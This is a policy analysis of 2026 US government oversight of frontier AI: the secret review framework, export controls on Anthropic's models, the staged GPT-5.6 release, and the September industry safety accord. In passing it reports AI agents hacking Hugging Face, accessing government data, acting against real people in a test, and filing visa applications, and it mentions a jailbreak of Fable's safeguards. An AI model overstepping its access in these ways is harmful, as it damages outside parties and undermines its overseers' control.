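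Reports differ on how many companies attended. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful did. 高 reports more than ten, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms. There may have been more than one session, since Axios refers to "meetings".

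Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the August meeting. This and the earlier reports that three companies had commented in July could both be true if those three had seen a draft but not the final version. In that case, the government would have made the last changes alone, and the August meeting would have been closer to a briefing than a negotiation.

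It is also uncertain what the companies agreed to. Nolan writes that those at the meeting accepted the arrangement, while Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final. Two people told Mitchell that some of those involved thought they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others thought this was because the framework was designed to change as the technology does.

### What is documented about the framework, and what is only reported

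The government has confirmed very little about the framework's contents. Its records, described below, show that a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" exists and is dated 31 July. Most of what is known about its terms comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the August meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account.

| Subject | Executive Order 14409 (public text) | August framework (unnamed sources) |
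|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for advanced cyber abilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded for now |
| Version of the model | Developers may ask about models "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Who carries out the review | Several agencies design it, and the NSA director sets the threshold | Various officials, with no single agency in charge |
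| Protection during review | "Appropriate" requirements, not specified | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported definition of a covered model is broader than the order's because it includes national security risks, which could involve biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, but narrower because it exempts open-weight models. If the reports are accurate, officials and companies changed the scope of the review after the president had signed the order.

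Axios reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan's source said the same. This is one of the better-supported details, since both outlets got it from people familiar with the briefings. Vague terms can help two sides reach a deal quickly, but they postpone the argument over what the terms mean until a particular model is ready, when the developer has a launch date to protect and officials can decide the meaning.

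The exclusion of open-weight models came shortly after lobbying by Nvidia, one of their main American supporters. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the meeting, and Nvidia staff attended the talks. These contacts don't show that Huang obtained the exclusion. According to Mitchell, officials told the companies that they might extend the framework to open models later.

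Asking for nearly finished models lets officials test something close to what customers will use, and developers don't have to reveal early versions. But it leaves less time to fix a serious problem. A weakness may be much harder to correct four weeks before a launch than during training, and by then the company has more reason to argue that it doesn't matter.

The limit on employees' access is the hardest term to interpret. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but didn't specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a major concession because companies use their unreleased models in their own work. The term could instead apply to government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk when the government receives a model, and access logs would serve that purpose. I find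 the second reading more likely, but we would need the text to confirm it.

### The decision not to publish

Officials told the companies at the August meeting that the framework would stay private, a decision first reported in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The officials also said the White House would hold a public event that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor. Two months earlier, the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, Gizmodo reported.

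The order did not require this secrecy, since it classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework. When Axios asked about the framework, the White House official gave no reason for the secrecy and replied that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported two reasons that others had heard: national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

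Critics mostly accepted that some of the material should be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They conceded that the government might need to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

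To get the text, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House science office soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

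In a letter dated 30 October, the cyber office refused to release any of the 30 remaining records, which run to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The letter included an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

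The index gives the best documentary evidence of how the bargaining worked. One record is a draft order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, which includes discussion of the government's legal powers. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that name the trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government drew these names from confidential customer lists it had received.

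In practice, it seems the companies proposed customers and the government approved them. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The August text may describe a procedure that was already in use.

In the October letter, the government also gave its first detailed reasons for secrecy. It said that releasing the material "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of the customer lists, and legal protections for presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

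A company's customer list is plainly sensitive, but the case for withholding the whole framework is harder to assess. The national security exemption applies to classified information, yet the official's remark in August suggested that at least part of the framework was unclassified. The protection for internal deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, but the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The government may have answers to both points, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them.

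### What secrecy does to the bargaining

The main penalty for breaking a voluntary arrangement is damage to a company's reputation, and secret terms remove that penalty. Nobody outside the August framework can check whether the companies or the government kept their promises. If officials keep a model for 45 days, or a developer hands over a weaker version than it should have, the public will probably not find out.

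Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a good bargain from one captured by the companies. Three leading developers edited the draft together, and they may have improved its security terms, weakened its safety terms or done both. Congress is in much the same position as the public, even though legislators are working on their own rules for frontier models, as the coalition points out in its letter. A legislature that hasn't seen an agreement can't object to particular terms, let alone use the kind of veto in Hansen's models.

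Companies that were not invited may have to prepare for a review without knowing its terms. Suppose one of them plans to release a closed model on 1 October. If the framework covers the model, the company may need to have a nearly final version ready by the start of September, arrange secure storage and prepare a list of early customers. It can ask officials whether the model is covered, but it may have to reveal details of the unreleased model before it learns the terms for handling that information. Semafor reported concern in the industry that such companies would stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the large companies that have read the rules.

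Some secrecy can improve a bargain. A company will speak more openly about a flaw in its model if rivals and potential attackers cannot read the minutes, and secret tests are harder to game. These are good reasons to keep test questions, results and customer lists secret, but not the length of the review or what happens when it ends.

De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, under export controls, the US government has for decades published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar approach for AI, with a public measure that tells developers when to expect a review and secret tests that decide the result. Developers could release the model when the review period expires unless officials named the legal power they were using to stop it. Developers could then plan around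 a date, and officials would have to justify any delay.

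## Can a firm refuse?

Executive Order 14409 lets developers decline the review but does not specify how the government will respond if they do. In 2026 Anthropic refused two demands from the Trump administration, though the evidence for the second refusal comes mainly from officials' accounts. The government responded each time by using a legal power. OpenAI agreed to a request in June and released its model to the public 13 days after the limited launch.

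### The Pentagon dispute

The first refusal concerned military use of Anthropic's models, not safety testing. It matters here because every other developer could see what followed.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court opinion's account of what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days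 to accept that language, and Anthropic refused two days later.

When the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it went further than buying elsewhere. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models when Hegseth determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later an official ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose business with companies that had no dispute with it. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the government had never applied the designation to an American company.

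OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had taken note of how the government treated its rival. That is plausible, though OpenAI may have wanted the contract anyway.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Press Rundown reported that Anthropic was considering whether to seek further review and that the judges had delayed the ruling from taking effect.

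Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, but the time the cases took may matter more for bargaining. In the almost seven months between the designation and the appeals ruling, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that expects to win in court may still give in if its product will be out of date before the case ends.

### How an export control took a model off the market

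Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for selected cyber defenders. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The directive to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters are private and take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. The department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas Anthropic's covered every foreign national,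 including those living in the United States and those working for the company.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could only be sure of obeying the rule about foreigners by shutting everyone out of the models, including Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. One piece of evidence for this is an official's statement to Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences, a purpose that has little to do with citizenship.

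The letter gave no specific reason. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has given the fullest account of what came next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The official who spoke to Axios also described a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable. Anthropic's two public statements on the affair do not mention a request. The earlier one, *Statement on the US government directive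 to suspend access* (2026), objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

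If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers almost nothing. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may also have feared that one successful jailbreak would lead to worse ones. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

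The talks lasted 18 days. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

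The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who used the models, because they could approve each organisation that got Mythos but not the millions of people who would use Fable.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were strong, the government probably wanted more than the new filter.

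Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said its staff would work alongside government testers. It promised to notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share reports on attackers with it before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments were new, while others continued existing work.

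The government attached a consequence to breaking at least part of the deal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

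No statute required Anthropic to make its promises, but it made them while an order kept its best models off the market. If Anthropic breaks them, it could lose its main product again. CAISI's ordinary testing agreements have no known penalty like this.

The company had other reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry if the government could switch off its models. Washington was under pressure too. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, and some European lawmakers were already calling the government's power to do this a "kill switch". A threat is less credible when carrying it out would hurt the side making it, which may be why the ban was short.

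### Who approved GPT-5.6's first customers?

Before GPT-5.6 was public, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group. A source told Axios that the offices asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". He told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* reports that OpenAI told Fortune it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Together, these accounts describe a process in which the company proposed customers and officials decided.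 The index of withheld government records supports this, since the messages to companies about approved partners begin on 25 June, the day before the preview.

It is less clear which officials made the decisions. Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), a Chinese summary that gives no source for the detail, says OpenAI sent its list to the Commerce Department, the Treasury and White House offices. That fits Lutnick's wish for every relevant part of the government to approve the model, but it needs better confirmation. The criteria for accepting a customer are not public, nor is the number officials turned down, if any.

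CAISI tested the model during the preview, and news broke on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

Altman's memo is hard to reconcile with that statement. If officials approved each customer, OpenAI did not have sole control over the release. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The claim rests on one unnamed source, but such a warning would make the request much closer to an instruction.

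OpenAI said it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A company would reason this way if it expected refusal to bring a longer delay. But fear of ending up like Anthropic cannot fully explain OpenAI's agreement, because OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models.

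| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Export-control order | Request |
| When it came | Three days after release | Before release |
| Main concern | A way round the safeguards | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who could use the model | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 partners at first |
| Length | 19 days | 13 days |
| What came before its end | A new filter and promises about future models | More testing by CAISI |

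Anthropic reportedly refused, and lost only about a week more by doing so than OpenAI lost by agreeing. The larger differences are that Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using and now operates under a written threat of another shutdown.

### The argument that this is licensing

A licence is permission a company needs before it can lawfully do something. No US statute requires one for releasing an AI model, so critics on both the left and the right who speak of "de facto" licensing are making a claim about what happens in practice.

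The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It thinks developers will treat requests as orders because the export controls put an implied threat behind every later request. It warns that an administration could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar view of the system in October 2026.

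Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that since Mythos the country has had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules", as Roytburg and Nolan report. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval for a model as capable as Mythos, and that officials don't seem to know either. This makes an informal system worse for a company than a strict but published one, because the company cannot prepare to meet a standard that does not exist.

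R Street calls the Fable order "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", applied with less process than the voluntary framework, and objects that the government acted against Anthropic alone, although the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Hegseth gave that objection some support by publicly celebrating the controls and saying they showed why he was right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon.

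*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the GPT-5.6 request as settling whether Anthropic was a special case. After officials restricted a second company's model, it was harder to argue that they were only punishing Anthropic and easier to argue that they were controlling releases in general. But officials may still have treated the two companies unequally, since Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request.

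### The replies

The White House's main reply is that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But the order's licensing clause doesn't limit powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those powers.

A better reply is that the danger was real. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The law firm Mayer Brown, which doubts parts of the legal case, accepts that worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. Anthropic had also made much of this argument itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". In July, Mythos 5 agents acted against real people and organisations during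 a British test. The agents ran without Anthropic's cyber filters, so the incident is evidence that the underlying model needed care, but much weaker evidence that Fable was unsafe to sell.

A real danger would justify some restriction, but it would not show that taking part was voluntary. Governments require licences for medicines and aircraft because the dangers are real.

Defenders can also reply that a company may decline a request. This is formally true, and the arrangement can be called "voluntary" only because of it. But if the officials' account is right, Anthropic did decline a request, and the order followed. A source familiar with the August framework told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A firm might want that for ordinary commercial reasons, such as winning contracts.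 After June, it also had to consider whether it could keep selling its models.

### What the executive can do without a new law

A president cannot create a general licensing requirement alone, because agencies have only the powers that Congress has given them. Officials therefore had to find an existing law that could apply to Fable.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter cited. The first lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That provision covers a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country, including American allies, a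 breadth that Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers the company controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

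Rozenshtein still finds the legal case plausible. Export rules cover "technology", which they define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers might count as technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

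The government could also argue that giving a rival access to Fable is equivalent to giving it the model, because the rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. The same essay calls this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code. An order based on emergency sanctions powers would face a separate obstacle, since the law granting those powers protects "informational materials", which might include what a model writes.

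One customer did sue, on 23 June. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with little to decide. The government can therefore threaten to use the power again without having had to defend it.

A request is even harder to challenge. If OpenAI had sued over the GPT-5.6 preview, the government could have answered that the company had agreed to it and had never needed permission. Officials can therefore use informal bargaining to get a delay that they might not be able to defend in court if they had ordered it.

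Anthropic and the Center for American Progress object to an official being able to block a model by private letter, but not to the government having a blocking power. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

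### Telling coercion from cooperation

OpenAI's agreement to the testing does not show whether the government coerced it, because a company would have agreed whether it welcomed the testing or feared an export-control letter.

Better evidence would be what officials said before OpenAI agreed. The preview was coerced, whatever either side called it, if they told the company what would happen if it refused, and cooperative if they presented test results and OpenAI changed its mind about the risk. The emails and memos that could show which happened are private. Altman's "bad news" suggests that OpenAI had not decided on its own to wait, although it did plan two more weeks of human testing before the general launch.

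It would also help to know whether officials apply the same standard to every company. A government concerned only with security should restrict two models with the same ability in the same way, whoever made them. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was offline, even though both could apparently do what Amazon's researchers had reported. Officials may have had a reason they could not publish, such as what else Fable could do if someone fully bypassed its safeguards. Without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell whether officials had such a reason or were acting on a grudge against the company.

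Restrictions have ended on different terms. GPT-5.6 was released after more testing, as one would expect if officials had been waiting for evidence about the model. Anthropic fixed the reported flaw but also had to promise to cooperate on models it had not yet built, which looks more like a concession made to reach a settlement than part of fixing a defect.

On this evidence, Anthropic was coerced, whether or not that was justified. OpenAI probably acted out of a mixture of cooperation and coercion. It had been cooperating before the threat appeared, but it then accepted a delay it did not want, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, its closest rival.

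The government kept approving customers after the summer. Its withheld messages about trusted partners run until 17 September, a period that includes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 4 September. Some releases in early autumn therefore probably went through a similar process, though the messages may concern other models. The index of records ends in mid-September, so it does not show how officials handled later releases.

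In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let UK AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The British institute has no equivalent of Lutnick's letter, so the companies may have refused simply because they could. The American review may also have played a part, since Washington had not made clear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

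## Who wrote the September 2026 White House accord, and what does it require?

President Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The chief executive of one of the companies had proposed it. In June, by contrast, Anthropic bargained with the government while an export-control order kept its best models off the market. The September accord doesn't require the companies to give the government anything. They promised to control their own models, check that the controls work, and hire an outsider to check the controls again.

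### What brought the companies and the president together

Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which their AI agents broke into outside systems, sometimes during tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Duball credits that incident with starting the latest push for safety.

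On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the hack. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit in California, in which the plaintiffs argued that the company could not escape liability because the agent had acted on its own. Developers therefore risked liability in court even if Congress did nothing.

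In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns when the executives arrived for lunch at the White House.

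That morning, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for "guardrails", Rugaber and colleagues report. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration kept this preference even though, according to Nextgov, which published Robles's article, OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

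Congress was not close to acting either. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive".

Under the bargaining model, an agreement should demand little when a law is unlikely. But the midterm elections were five weeks away, and Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for Democratic control of Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. By acting early, the companies could leave the public with less reason to fight for a law, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. The accord also let Trump respond to public fear of AI without restricting the technology.

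### How much of the text did Mark Zuckerberg write?

The main account of the drafting is Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), which traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) gives more of Semafor's reporting. Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson at the dinner. Afterwards he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed what principles the executives might bring to Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang encouraged other guests to back it.

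One source told Semafor this, and two others confirmed it. Politico then confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

This is good evidence that Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated a draft, but weaker evidence that he wrote the version Trump signed. Semafor's headline uses the word "shaped", and Politico's sources say other people made changes. Nobody has published an earlier draft, so outsiders can't tell whether officials strengthened, weakened or only tidied the text.

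In May, Zuckerberg reportedly helped to stop an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with new models. Four months later he proposed the first draft of the accord, which gave the government no access to them. Anyone who wanted different terms had to argue for changes to his draft. He told reporters that the aim was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". The companies settled on a text in about a week.

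### Who signed, and who did not

Trump signed the accord along with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later lists show SpaceX instead.

Two large developers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have explained why. Microsoft had agreed in May to government testing in both the United States and Britain, so a general dislike of outside scrutiny does not obviously explain its decision. Both companies had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. Nvidia did sign the accord, although its main business is selling chips.

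### The four commitments

The accord fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which the text calls "four layers of controls and audits".

| Commitment | Who defines the standard? | Who sees the result? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | The internal team and the board committee | The company fixes the problem |
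| Internal monitoring | The company | The board committee | The team ensures that the company fixes the problem |
| External auditor | The company, since the auditor checks its controls against its own intentions | The board committee | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
| Board committee | The company | Nobody outside the company is entitled to see it | Nothing specified |

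The first commitment is to "implement robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they apply during training as well as after release. This improves on promises that cover only the period just before launch, because a model can break into someone else's system while its developer is still testing it.

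The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most demanding line in the accord because it describes a result, and an outsider who is hacked can tell that a company has failed. For other dangers, the accord sets no test or threshold and requires no response beyond fixing "issues". If a company's controls showed that a model could help design a chemical weapon, the company would not clearly have to stop training it, delay its release or tell anyone.

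Under the second commitment, each company must "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems. Neither the accord nor the 2023 commitments define "empower". The definition matters because, according to reports about OpenAI, staff there had noticed a problem but could not make executives act on it. The accord does not mention any power for the team to halt a test. However, the board committee receives the team's reports, so the team can raise problems without going through executives.

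The third commitment is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company chooses the auditor, who judges the controls against the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch half of its model's attempts to reach the internet without permission. If the auditor stages 200 attempts and the monitor catches 100, it is operating as intended and the company passes, even though the other 100 got through.

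The fourth commitment gives oversight to an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company addresses their findings. This could matter at a company whose board has rarely looked at safety tests, because directors who have received a written warning cannot later say they knew nothing. The committee's power will depend on who can appoint and remove its members, which the accord leaves to each company.

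The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. In the closing lines, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The companies said they were committed to the measures whether or not a law required them. They did not promise to support any legislation, so a signatory could oppose every bill that Congress considers without breaking the accord.

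Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The government announced no way of enforcing it.

### The task force asks for more

At the signing, Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

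The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

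The accord does not require companies to tell the government about incidents. But that same week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". They did not say what they would do to a company that reported late. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early.

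Clayton may also give the industry more formal authority by letting it set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Bessent's summer proposal for an industry-funded regulator was similar, but that regulator would have answered to a government agency.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the task force met representatives of the six companies and they agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table below shows what the companies and the government have still not defined.

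| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor must examine, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What the minimum is |
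| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

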